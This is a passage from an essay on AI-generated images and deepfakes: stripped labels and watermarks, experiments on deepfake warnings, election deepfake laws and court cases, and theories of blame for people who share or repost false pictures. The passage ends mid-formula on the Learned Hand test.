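On 31 July 2026 an X account that mostly publishes AI clips about real events posted one of New York mayor Zohran Mamdani sitting without applauding at a soldier's funeral. The caption included "(Video: AI)", which readers saw only if they expanded it, and the post had a "Made with AI" label. The next day another account posted the video without the note or the label and invited readers to be outraged. Thompson's *FAKE Video Shows Zohran Mamdani Not Applauding At Funeral* (2026) compares the clip with a livestream of the service, which shows Mamdani clapping. Thompson also noticed that the label disappeared when another website embedded the original post. The label was part of X's page, and the embedded version didn't include it.

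Removing the marks took more effort in the other example. A clip that seemed to come from a news helicopter, showing paramedics chasing a runaway stretcher down a hill, appeared on X in January 2026 and again in March with the caption "Live look at the plan for Iran". Thompson's *FAKE Video Shows Paramedics Chasing Runaway Gurney* (2026) identifies three blurred patches where a tool had removed watermarks. The paramedics' heads disappear when they run through the blur. The March caption was a joke, so its writer may not have meant to fool anyone, and it's unclear who removed the watermarks.

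People can also be misled when the marks stay in place. Just before Canada's election in April 2025, a TikTok account posted a deepfake of the prime minister, Mark Carney, announcing a phase-out of older cars. The video had a label, a caption naming the voice-cloning tool, and the tool's watermark. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* records more than two million views, and comments from people who clearly believed it. Popular TikTok users then began to repeat the claim in their own words without showing the footage, and one of their videos got almost four million views. No watermark could have helped there, because the claim was spreading without the original video. The same would be true if Carla had phoned the road authority and described the picture.

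### What a label does to belief

A viewer who knows that a model made a recording should give it no weight as evidence. The recording is equally likely to exist whether or not the event happened, so the odds formula leaves the odds unchanged. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people can disregard such a recording.

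Participants in the first two experiments watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, appears to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. Some watched a deepfake version after a warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. All participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

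In the first experiment, with 175 people, warned viewers averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40, a gap of almost one standard deviation (d = 0.96). The second, with 275 people, added viewers who saw the deepfake without a warning. They averaged 2.14, compared with 0.62 for those given the specific warning and −0.29 for the control group, so the warning removed roughly three-fifths of the video's effect. Of the 47 warned viewers who said they thought the video was a deepfake, 21 still based a judgement of guilt on what Carter said in it. A third experiment, with 223 people and an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, had similar results.

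Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a difficulty with these results. Carter was invented for the experiment, and participants may have judged him as they would a character in a film, where a confession settles the question of guilt. The groups were also small, some with fewer than 40 people.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) studied the second problem in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which reports two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician. A warning lowered their ratings of his guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those of people who had seen no video. A warning combined with an introduction of the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions only about halved the video's effect. One explanation is that a warning removes the culprit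 from the story, and people fill the gap with whatever they have. If that is right, a label on Ana's picture would help Carla less than a photograph of the dry tunnel, which would fill the gap.

General warnings work less well. Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants only that deepfakes exist. The warning didn't make them more likely to think the video they watched was fake, but it lowered their ratings of Carter's guilt even when the video was real, from 2.18 to 1.49. Posters telling everyone to beware of AI would therefore reduce the value of genuine recordings, which is the loss Rini feared.

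Most labels are smaller than these warnings, and people meet them while scrolling. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI pictures, including one that Eliot Higgins had made with Midjourney. Labels of all kinds lowered belief in the claims, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. The plain "AI-Generated" label was among the weaker ones, lowering belief by 0.14 in the first experiment, compared with 0.27 for "Manipulated". The "AI-Generated" label reduced willingness to share by only 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. That makes sense if people share pictures because they're funny or annoying, and Ben might well have posted Ana's joke even with a label on it.

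Labels also affect the posts that don't have them. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) had 1,354 people in the US and the EU judge 24 posts each, with labels shown to only some participants. Half the posts had AI images and half had images made by people, and half of each kind made true claims. For false claims with AI images, participants judged correctly 84.9% of the time with labels and 82.1% without. But participants who saw labels believed true claims less when the image was synthetic, and they fell more often for false claims illustrated with real photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false than people who saw no labels.

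*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, also found that labelling some pictures made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic. Unlike the study by Wittenberg and colleagues, it found that labels made people less willing to share, even when the claims were true. Both studies asked people what they would do but didn't track what they did, so the effect on real sharing is uncertain.

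A picture without a label may still be synthetic. Suppose that half of the realistic pictures in a feed are synthetic and that platforms never label a real photograph by mistake. At the labelling rates Indicator measured in March, an unlabelled picture would have a 46% chance of being synthetic on Instagram and a 25% chance on LinkedIn. Both figures are too low for the wider internet, because the audit used only tools from large companies that mark at least some of their output.

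### Who can rely on a mark

Ana's caption worked for the people she sent it to, but it gave strangers almost no protection. This weakness is now well known. Higgins's pictures lost their explanation in 2023, newspapers have tested how platforms handle labels, and OpenAI tells users that its metadata can be lost in an upload. Ana could have done better by asking for "AI joke" to be written across the picture, which many image models will do, and the words would have stayed on Ben's copy wherever it went. That doesn't mean she had a duty to ask, since she had an audience of eight friends and few people label their jokes this way. But a person who posts a realistic picture of a public emergency to thousands of followers can't use a caption to disclaim responsibility for what happens to the copies.

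The missing caption is poor evidence that Ben had bad intentions, since captions are lost by default when someone saves a picture. He would have had to retype it, and people forget to do that. A blurred watermark is much stronger evidence, at least against whoever blurred it, because watermarks don't get blurred by accident.

Platforms that strip Content Credentials from uploads are harder to excuse than Ben, who did it once. They do it automatically to millions of files, and their owners have usually promised not to. The companies can fairly reply that metadata is fragile and that labels have side effects, but neither point explains why a company would fail to recognise pictures from its own model.

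Providers decide whether the mark is visible, and a visible mark shifts some responsibility to the people who see it. ZDF's editors had little defence after broadcasting a clip with Sora's logo on it, whereas Carla had a much better defence because the picture she saw had no visible mark.

Despite these faults, labelling does some good. People who would otherwise take a picture at face value believe it a little less when it is labelled. Labelling also gives honest users an easy way to disclose that their content is synthetic. Hidden marks can speed up a correction. A road authority that found SynthID in Ana's picture would still have sent someone to check the tunnel, but it could have replied to Carla's post before they got there.

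## What each person knew or should have known

Ben may have lost Ana's caption by accident, left it out as a prank or deleted it to frighten people. Carla would have seen the same post in each case, and only Ben's state of mind would differ. Criminal lawyers have exact terms for such states of mind, and they call the one that a crime requires its mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind".

### Four states of mind

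Older American criminal laws punished people for acting "maliciously" or "wickedly", words with no fixed meaning. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published the Model Penal Code, a draft for states to copy into their own laws. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the drafters wanted legislatures to use only four terms, which run from most to least culpable. Section 2.02 of the Code defines them roughly like this:

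- Purpose: the person's conscious aim is to cause the result.
- Knowledge: the person is aware of the relevant fact, or is practically certain that the result will follow.
- Recklessness: the person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it, which is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- Negligence: the person is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it, and the failure to notice is a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take.

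A reckless person sees the risk and goes ahead, while a negligent person doesn't see it. Everyday carelessness meets neither definition, because both require a gross departure from normal standards.

Prosecutors have to prove the required state of mind for each element of a crime. Suppose a state made it a crime to alarm the public with a false picture. One element would be that the picture is false and another that it alarms people. Someone can know that a picture is false without considering whether it will alarm anyone.

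Ana knew the flood was invented, but she neither wanted nor expected strangers to believe in it. She had a general idea that pictures spread, which isn't the same as being aware of a substantial risk. A reasonable person who had captioned a joke and sent it to eight friends would not have done much more.

In another version of the case, Ana sends the picture without the caption and everything else stays the same. If she hopes to fool her friends for a minute, she purposely misleads them, but not the road authority. If she wonders whether somebody might take the picture seriously and sends it anyway, she is reckless. If that possibility never occurs to her, she is at most negligent, and probably not even that if her friends are used to getting such pictures from her.

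Ben also knew the picture was fake. If he noticed that nothing in his post marked it as a joke, he was reckless about misleading people. If he didn't notice, he may have been negligent. The case against him is stronger than the case against Ana because he chose a public audience and knew who would see the picture.

Suppose instead that Ben deletes the caption so that people will believe in the flood. He acts with purpose towards their false belief, but he may be only reckless about the closure, since he can want to fool commuters without wanting anyone to shut a road. If he deletes it because the joke is funnier without an explanation, he doesn't aim to deceive anybody, but the Code treats him as knowingly deceiving some readers if he is practically certain that they will fall for it.

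Carla didn't know that the picture was fake, and the worst charge against her is that she should have checked. If she had thought the water looked odd and shared the post anyway, she would have been aware of a risk. But recklessness also requires the risk to be unjustifiable, and warning drivers about a flood that may be real is a decent reason to risk being wrong, especially if she said she wasn't sure. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that something is so counts as knowing it, unless that person actually believes otherwise. If Carla had thought the picture was almost certainly fake and shared it for the reactions, she would count as knowing that it was fake.

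### False messages in British law

Real offences are much narrower than this imaginary one. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland the closest match is the false communications offence in section 179 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since 31 January 2024. A person commits it by sending a message, without a reasonable excuse, that conveys information they know to be false, intending it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience. The likely audience includes anyone who could foreseeably see a later post that shares the content. It doesn't matter who created the content, so Ben could commit the offence by passing on Ana's picture.

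He almost certainly didn't intend to harm anyone, because he wanted to make people laugh. Ana is even safer, because her captioned message conveyed only that she had made a joke, and even without the caption she would not have intended harm. Carla believed what she shared. Even if she had doubted it, she would probably be safe, because suspecting that something is false is not the same as knowing it.

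Parliament set a lower bar two sections later for threats of death or serious harm. Under section 181, it is enough that the sender was reckless about whether someone would fear that the threat was real, whereas recklessness isn't enough for the false information offence.

The kind of harm matters too. Suppose Ben deletes the caption because he wants the tunnel closed and traffic disrupted. He knows the picture is false and means to cause trouble, but a two-hour queue is neither a psychological nor a physical injury, so he commits the offence only if he also means to frighten or hurt people. Whoever made the Lancaster bridge picture might avoid liability under section 179 for the same reason. Prosecutors in England and Wales could instead consider public nuisance, which Parliament redefined in 2022 and which covers people who are reckless about causing the public serious inconvenience.

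*New communications offences enacted by the Online Safety Act 2023* (Antoniou, 2024) lists internet trolls among the people the false communications offence targets, and a determined troll has the required knowledge and intention. Prosecutions still seem to be rare. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, cites Crown Prosecution Service figures showing 23 for false communications and hundreds for threatening ones. Recognised news publishers and licensed broadcasters are exempt, so a British channel that made ZDF's mistake could not commit the offence.

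### Election deepfakes and labelled parody

Several American states have made it illegal to spread deepfakes in elections. The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* defines a deep fake as a recording or image, made by technical means, "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows someone saying or doing something that never happened. Spreading one is a crime if the sharer knows it is a deep fake or recklessly disregards whether it is one. The sharer must also lack the depicted person's consent and intend to injure a candidate or influence an election. The law applies only in certain periods before the vote, and most offenders face up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both.

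The original 2023 version also covered anyone who "reasonably should know" that the item was a deep fake, which is a negligence standard. The 2024 amendment replaced those words with "reckless disregard", according to a marked-up copy on AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The law therefore no longer covers people like Carla, who never suspect a fake.

Two of the people who challenged this law had roles much like Ana's and Ben's. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who publishes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan, posted an AI-generated video in which an imitation of Kamala Harris, then vice president, says things she never said. Kohls labelled it "PARODY" and added a disclaimer. Elon Musk shared it on X, which he owns, without mentioning either. Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator, reshared Musk's post, also without a label. Franson had voted for the deepfake law, but she and Kohls then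 sued to block it.

Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, wrote for a federal appeals court that Kohls had no case, because his labels told viewers not to take the videos as fact and they were therefore not deep fakes. Franson's post left out the label, so a reasonable person could have believed that the video showed Harris, and there was evidence that a sitting governor and a sitting senator had thought it realistic. The law therefore arguably covered what Franson did. Whether a file is a deep fake can thus depend on the words posted with it. On this reading, the caption does for Kohls what Ana hoped hers would do, but only until someone else reposts the video without it.

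The judges decided only who could sue and whether to suspend the law at once, not whether Franson had broken it or whether it is constitutional. They refused to suspend it because Franson had waited more than sixteen months before asking. According to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the court also refused a rehearing, and the case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar suit by X.

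Kohls did better in California. A law there, AB 2839, covered election content that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record", and it exempted parody only if the maker added an official disclaimer. The state argued that Kohls's jokes were safe even without one because they didn't pretend to be authentic. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California answered that ordinary people had mistaken such videos for real ones. He also objected to the disclaimer, which in many cases would have filled the screen and "would kill the joke".

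Mendez agreed that political deepfakes threaten elections. But he held that the law restricted far more speech than necessary, because nobody had to prove that the content had fooled or injured anyone, and almost any recipient could sue, even over a repost. He suggested that a narrower law might survive if it covered lies that actually interfere with voting, or false claims about checkable facts such as the date and place of a vote. A claim that a tunnel is flooded is just as checkable, so his reasoning wouldn't necessarily defeat a careful law against false alarms.

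His order protects only the people who sued. California appealed in September 2025, although the brief described on the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* page concerns a companion law about platforms. Federal judges have since ruled against similar laws elsewhere. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Hawaii's was struck down in January. Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reported in September that a judge in Montana had sided with a political committee accused of breaking a new election law. According to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026), the dispute concerned campaign material showing three candidates with pride flags and pronoun buttons.

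Ana's picture shows a tunnel and no candidate, so none of these election laws would apply to it. A broader law probably wouldn't cover her either if it required the same person to know the content was false and have a bad purpose. That combination can be missing when a picture reaches several audiences. Ana knows the picture is false but has no wish to deceive, while Carla spreads a false belief in good faith. Legislators have some reason to leave this gap open, because a law against careless sharing would also discourage jokes and warnings that nobody has had time to confirm.

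### A fake filed in court

Purpose is much less in doubt when someone files a picture in court, because people almost always submit exhibits to be taken as evidence. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, plaintiffs without a lawyer asked the court in March 2025 to decide the case in their favour. They filed videos that appeared to show a witness named Geri Haas. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes Judge Victoria Kolakowski comparing two of the videos with a third that seemed genuine. The woman in the two suspect videos had a different accent, spoke without natural pauses, and moved her mouth out of sync with her words. In another exhibit, someone had pasted a man in colour into a black-and-white security camera image.

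Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to explain themselves under oath. Maridol Mendones, a plaintiff, admitted that the Haas videos involved AI but said that Haas had supplied them. Berman, who analysed the ruling, reports that the judge rejected this explanation partly because the metadata named an iPhone 6 Plus, which can't run Apple's AI features. The phone model proves little by itself, because people can make deepfakes with other software, and the judge also suspected that someone had added to the metadata. But the plaintiffs gave other doubtful answers, saying that one chat screenshot came from Instagram and another from Zoom, although both seemed to show the same app.

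The judge found that the plaintiffs had intentionally submitted false evidence, and dismissed their case for good. Like Carla's readers with Ben, she could not know their intentions directly, so she inferred them from what they had filed and how badly their explanations fitted it. But she declined to refer them for criminal prosecution, which she called "too severe and not sufficiently remedial". According to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*, she refused in November to reconsider the dismissal.

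Fake evidence can do much more harm than disrupting a housing case. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, Heaton, Cleary and Navin describe a woman in Florida who spent two days in jail after her former boyfriend allegedly fabricated text messages with AI. Prosecutors took eight months to drop the charges. In such cases the main wrong is presenting the content as proof. If a driver found Ana's picture online and filed it in a lawsuit against the road authority, knowing it was synthetic, the driver, not Ana, would be in the position of the Mendones plaintiffs.

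### Blame without awareness

Criminal law mostly doesn't punish people for failing to think. Under the Model Penal Code, if a law specifies no state of mind, prosecutors must prove at least recklessness. But even if Ben never wondered what strangers would make of his post, the drivers in the queue could still reasonably be annoyed with him.

Holly Smith's "Culpable Ignorance" (1983) discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. A recent medical journal had warned against the treatment, but the doctor hadn't read it. Smith calls not reading it a "benighting act" because it leaves the doctor ignorant of the danger. If the doctor knew that reading the journal was a duty and couldn't be bothered, blame for not reading it is easy to justify, but blame for the injury is harder, because the doctor was trying to help when giving the oxygen.

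Gideon Rosen generalized from this kind of case in "Culpability and Ignorance" (2003). He argues that a person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance is their own fault. It is their fault only if they earlier failed to do something they should have done, such as checking a fact or paying attention. They are to blame for that failure only if they knew it was wrong at the time, or if their not knowing was due to an even earlier fault. The chain can't go back forever, so any blame must trace back to an act or omission the person knew was wrong. One of Rosen's examples is an ancient Hittite lord who owns slaves and has never had any reason to question slavery. On Rosen's argument, the lord does something terrible but is not to blame for it.

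If Ana sends the picture without a caption and never imagines that anyone could believe it, Rosen would look for an earlier moment when she knew better. Perhaps a previous joke had fooled an aunt, and Ana decided to label such pictures but then knowingly didn't. If there was no such moment, she is blameless on his view, and so is Ben if he has never thought about misleading people.

That is hard to accept. Ben would be to blame if he had once worried about misleading people and brushed the worry aside, but if he never cared enough to worry, his indifference would excuse the harm he caused.

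George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) describes a well-known case of forgetting. Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. She gets caught up in an argument about a punishment, forgets the dog for hours, and comes back to find it unconscious. She never decided to take a risk, but most people would blame her. Sher argues that her lapse fell below a standard that applied to her and came from her own attitudes and habits of mind, so she is responsible for it even though she didn't choose it. But she didn't choose all of those habits, and devoted owners sometimes forget their dogs.

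In "Responsibility and the Negligence Standard" (2010), Joseph Raz bases responsibility for negligence on competence. Adults can reliably do many ordinary things, such as carrying a full cup of tea across a room, and they think of themselves as able to do them. If they spill the tea, they can't treat the spill as something that just happened to them without giving up their claim to be competent. Raz's notion of responsibility is wider than blame, which suits the tunnel case, because Ben might owe a correction even if he doesn't deserve much blame.

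Seana Shiffrin argues in "The Moral Neglect of Negligence" (2017) that inattention can itself be a wrong. People owe each other care, which includes watching for ways their own conduct might hurt someone. Someone who fails to watch has already broken that duty, so they can't excuse themselves by saying the risk never occurred to them.

The original Ana does well on all these views. She thought about being misunderstood and wrote a caption to prevent it. She didn't imagine what a friend might do with the file, but nobody could live with a duty to imagine every later use of every joke. If she had left out the caption, the philosophers would disagree about her. Rosen would excuse her unless she had once known better. Shiffrin's account would count against her if an attentive person would have seen the danger in sending that picture to those friends.

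Rosen's critics have the better argument about Ben. Ben knew the picture was fake and could easily have realized, without research or technical skill, that his readers didn't. His fault is still small, and smaller than if he had seen the problem and posted anyway. It is harder to blame whoever sharpened the Minneapolis frame, if that person took the added detail for real. To blame that person, a critic would have to show that anyone who publishes a picture of a killing should first find out how the software works.

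People can also learn later what their content has caused. If a commenter tells Ben that drivers are avoiding the tunnel because of his post, he can no longer say that he never thought of it, and if he leaves the post up, he does so knowingly. Criminal law seldom covers such a failure. Under the general rule in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, failing to act is a crime only where the law imposes a duty to act, and liability under section 179 depends on the sender's intention at the time of sending. But Rosen and his critics could agree about Ben from then on, because he knows better, and the same goes for Ana once she hears why the tunnel is closed.

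## Foreseeable misuse and the choices of other people

Ana labelled her joke and never imagined that Ben would post it without the label, though perhaps she should have. Even if she should have, the tunnel closed only because Ben, Carla and the road authority each chose to act, and it isn't obvious that Ana is responsible for other people's choices. Judges have long dealt with both problems, mostly in cases about accidents and gossip.

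### The kind of harm a careful person expects

In October 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship taking on fuel in Sydney Harbour, carelessly let a large amount of furnace oil spill into the water. It drifted to a wharf about 600 feet away, where men were welding. Their manager stopped the work, asked whether it was safe to continue, and decided it was. Two days later molten metal from the wharf set fire to cotton waste floating on debris, the oil caught fire, and the wharf burned.

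Under an English rule from 1921, careless people had to pay for all the direct consequences of their carelessness, even unforeseeable ones. The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, abandoned that rule in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), a case about a fire caused by furnace oil spilled from a ship. It made liability depend on whether the damage was "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The trial judge had found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water, so they were not liable for the fire, even though anyone could have predicted that the oil would foul the wharf owners' slipways. The Privy Council added that people can't escape liability just because the damage was indirect if they could have foreseen the intervening events.

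So Ana could be at fault even if she couldn't have foreseen Ben, Carla or a two-hour closure, as long as she should have foreseen harm of that kind. A lot then depends on how broadly we describe that kind of harm. Almost anyone can foresee that a stranger may believe a realistic picture, but far fewer would foresee that a road authority might close a tunnel because of one.

Courts have no formula for deciding whether another person's wrongdoing was foreseeable. In the Iowa Court of Appeals' *Hill v. Damm* (2011), a school bus driver let a thirteen-year-old girl off at her old stop, although her mother had arranged a different one a few days earlier. The old stop was near the business of a man whom the police were investigating for sexually abusing her. He hired someone to kill her. The bus company argued that it could have foreseen more abuse but not murder, and the trial judge agreed. The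 appeals court sent the case back for a jury to decide, because both descriptions of the danger were plausible and no rule determines which is right. It also noted that earlier incidents can make a risk foreseeable when it otherwise wouldn't be.

The Lancaster bridge picture was an incident of that sort, and afterwards CMS told organisations to expect more. The columnist John Oxley, in *How AI hoaxes could move markets*, warned that a fake crash or fire could draw emergency crews away from real ones. He compared the picture with a 2013 hoax in which hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report an explosion at the White House, and US shares lost hundreds of billions of dollars within minutes. Ana may never have heard of these incidents. A company that sells an image model can hardly use the same excuse, since it can pay people to follow such news.

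American lawyers have another way of setting the limit. The American Law Institute publishes summaries of accident law called Restatements, which courts can adopt. Steenson (2023) explains that courts applying the third Restatement use foreseeability to decide whether someone was careless, and then consider whether the harm was of the same general type that made the conduct wrongful. Section 29 limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", meaning wrongful in a way that lets the victim sue. In the drafters' example, a hunter hands his loaded shotgun to a friend's nine-year-old daughter, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because she might have shot someone, and a broken toe is a different type of harm, so he isn't liable for it.

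Section 34 applies the same limit when someone else's act, or a force of nature, also helps to cause the harm. In *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), where the Iowa Supreme Court adopted section 29, a couple had taken apart a trampoline and left it unsecured about 38 feet from a road. Weeks later a storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and crashed. The court let the case go to trial. If leaving a trampoline loose is careless because the wind may move it, the owners can't escape liability on the ground that the wind moved it. California's guidance for jurors, *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense*, quotes a related rule, under which a later act relieves the first person of liability if the results of that act were not foreseeable.

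Suppose Ana had posted the picture without a caption in a neighbourhood group of four hundred people. That would be careless because somebody might believe it and pass it on, so she couldn't blame the person who did, just as the couple couldn't blame the wind. If another member laughed at the picture while cycling and fell off, she would not be liable for the injury, as with the broken toe. In the original example, Ana did nothing careless, so section 29 doesn't apply.

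The Restatement's ordinary duty of care covers risks of physical harm, and American and English courts generally refuse damages in negligence for lost time or money alone. So even if Ana was careless, she would probably owe the delayed drivers nothing in law. The rules would apply directly only if, say, a driver crashed on the diversion. For the delay itself, they are at most a guide to what is fair.

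### When other people repeat a false statement

Courts have considered unauthorised copying most in defamation law, which deals with false statements that damage a reputation. Often the harm occurs when a listener repeats the statement to someone else. In *Ward v Weeks* (1830), Weeks spoke ill of Ward to Bryce, who repeated it to Bryer, who then stopped trusting Ward. The judges held that Weeks didn't have to pay, because the repetition was "the voluntary act of a free agent" over whom Weeks had no control.

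Later judges made exceptions. By 1891, a speaker in England was responsible for a repetition that he had authorised or intended, that followed naturally from what he said, or that the listener had a moral duty to make. Under a similar rule in section 576 of the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Torts, the original speaker is responsible for harm from a repetition only if the law protected the person who repeated the statement, the speaker authorised or intended the repetition, or the repetition was reasonably to be expected.

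In *Slipper v British Broadcasting Corporation* (1991), a retired detective complained that a BBC film had defamed him and that newspaper reviews had spread the insult. He argued that no critic could write a coherent review without repeating it. The BBC replied that it wasn't liable for what independent critics wrote unless it had authorised or intended the repetition, or they had been morally bound to make it. The Court of Appeal let him use the reviews to argue for higher damages. Lord Justice Bingham said that defamatory statements tend to "percolate through underground channels and contaminate hidden springs". Lord Justice Slade thought that an unauthorised repetition would normally break the chain of causation, but that each case depended on its facts.

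In *McManus & Ors v Beckham* (2002), the owners of a shop selling autographs alleged that the pop singer Victoria Beckham had told three customers that a signed photograph of her husband, the footballer David Beckham, was a fake, like everything else on sale there. Newspapers reported this, and the owners put their lost turnover at £37,225 in four months. The trial judge refused to let them rely on the newspaper reports, partly because Beckham hadn't known that any reporter was listening. The England and Wales Court of Appeal reversed that ruling, but didn't decide whether the owners' account was true.

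Lord Justice Waller was reluctant to have jurors ask only whether the repetition was foreseeable, because some repetition nearly always is. He suggested that a speaker should be liable if she knew that the press was likely to repeat the slander, or if a reasonable person in her position would have seen a significant risk that the press would repeat it and so increase the damage. Lord Justice Laws doubted that the idea of a broken chain explained anything. He wrote that judges who wanted an objective test of when a later act broke the chain were looking for a "pot of gold at the end of the rainbow", and that they really had to decide whether it was just to hold the first speaker liable.

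Waller's test fits the spread of pictures quite well because the test depends on the speaker's position. Eliot Higgins posted synthetic pictures of Donald Trump being arrested on a public account while possible charges against Trump were in the news, and anyone in his position would have expected people to copy them. Ana's position is closer to that of Weeks, who spoke to one man.

But the analogy fails at the start of the chain. In defamation cases the original statement is, or may be, already wrongful, and judges decide how much of the later damage the speaker is liable for. Ana truthfully presented her captioned picture to her friends as a joke. In *Slipper* the reviews mattered because they repeated the insult in the film, whereas Ben's post contained a claim that Ana had never made. Ben is in the original speaker's position, and Carla repeated his claim. It was natural for a stranger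 who believed there was a flood to warn other drivers, and Carla may even have felt a duty to. In the 1891 case Lord Justice Lopes said that nobody could have a duty to repeat something untrue, which seems harsh on people who honestly think that others are in danger.

A tunnel has no reputation to damage, and a joke need not defame anyone, so defamation law would matter more if Ana had drawn the mayor blocking the drains. A remark by Chief Baron Kelly in *Riding v Smith* (1876) is closer to the flood case. He thought a shopkeeper should be able to sue over a false report that one of his assistants had scarlet fever, because it would keep customers away even though it insulted nobody. A false report of a flood also keeps people away, but nobody made that report until Ben posted.

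### Free, deliberate and informed

In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to state the principle behind decisions like *Ward v Weeks*. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016) quotes their principle that a "free, deliberate and informed" act by a second person normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. This applies only if the second person is not working with the first and either intends the harm or recklessly risks it.

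Nobody forced Carla to share the post, but she thought the flood was real, so her act doesn't meet these conditions and doesn't shield Ana or Ben. The road authority's staff were no better informed than Carla. Even if they had doubted the picture, as Network Rail's staff may have doubted the one from Lancaster, they would have been acting on a duty to keep people safe, and Hart and Honoré didn't count an act done from duty as fully free. Courts take a similar view of rescuers. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounts the case of a man who went to the aid of a taxi driver, in which a lower court held that even a crime doesn't break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm was among the risks to be expected from the first party's conduct or from the rescue.

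Ben knew that the picture was synthetic, so his act may protect Ana, depending on his state of mind. If he deleted the caption to make people believe there was a flood, or realised that they might believe it and didn't care, he meets the conditions and the chain between Ana and the closure breaks. If he saved the picture and never noticed that the caption was missing, he knew that it was fake but not that he was presenting it as real, and the chain holds. So Ana is better protected when Ben's motives are worse. This is less odd than it looks, because an unbroken chain doesn't make her guilty. She can't rely on Ben's act, but she still has the defence that she took reasonable care.

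Michael Zimmerman rejected the principle itself in "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985). In his view, how responsible people are depends on what they did, foresaw and could control, and another person's later free choice doesn't by itself reduce it. Later choices often seem to reduce it because other people are hard to predict and control, but so is the weather. In one of Bazargan-Forward's examples, a builder leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight and a vandal takes it for a destructive joyride. In another, the builder forgets the parking brake when gales are forecast and the wind pushes the bulldozer into something. If he could foresee the vandal as easily as the wind, it is hard to see why he should be less to blame for the joyride than for the wind damage.

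Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, develops the objection with characters loosely based on *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of Omar, a violent robber who believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, 80% confident that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar does. Omar's act is free, deliberate and informed, and Blomberg says no legal system he knows of would convict Stringer. Yet Stringer chose the killing and predicted it as well as if he had pointed a gun himself. If he had told Omar a lie that was just as likely to work, American law could punish him for instigating murder, although he would have foreseen and wanted the same thing.

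Blomberg accepts that the legal rule may still be sensible, because judges see events from outside and afterwards, and people who lie or give orders leave better evidence of what they foresaw than people who tell the truth. There is also a moral reply. Ana can't send anyone a picture, lend a car or tell a secret without trusting other adults to behave reasonably, and if she had to answer for everything they freely did next, her least trustworthy friends would determine what she could safely do. So she may presume that Ben will be decent until she has reason to think otherwise. This keeps part of Hart and Honoré's principle while granting Zimmerman's main point, because the presumption fails when a careful person would expect the misuse. If Ben had already reposted two of her jokes as news, his free choice to do it again would do little to excuse her for sending him a third.

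Bazargan-Forward asks whether Ben's position makes his own conduct worse. The vandal wrongs the owner of the damaged property. He also wrongs the builder, by using the builder's mistake for a purpose the builder rejects and making him liable for the result. The builder has not wronged the vandal in any comparable way. The argument assumes that the first person was careless, and Ana wasn't, so she probably has nothing to pay. Still, Ben used her work for something she had tried to prevent, and she may now have to explain herself to the road authority. He owes her an apology and the drivers a correction.

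### What a precaution is worth

Bazargan-Forward also points out that the first person usually imposes a smaller risk than the second, because two things have to go wrong instead of one. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that one of Ana's friends will post the picture publicly without its caption, and a one in 100 chance that somebody will then act on it as evidence. All figures in this calculation are invented. Ana imposes a risk of one in 100,000, the product of the two chances, while Ben imposes a risk of one in 100 once he posts.

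Whether a risk that small deserves attention depends on what it would cost to reduce it. Section 3 of the third Restatement lists three main factors in deciding whether someone was careless: how likely the harm was, how severe it might be, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. The American judge Learned Hand had turned these into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A person is careless who skips a precaution when

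cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

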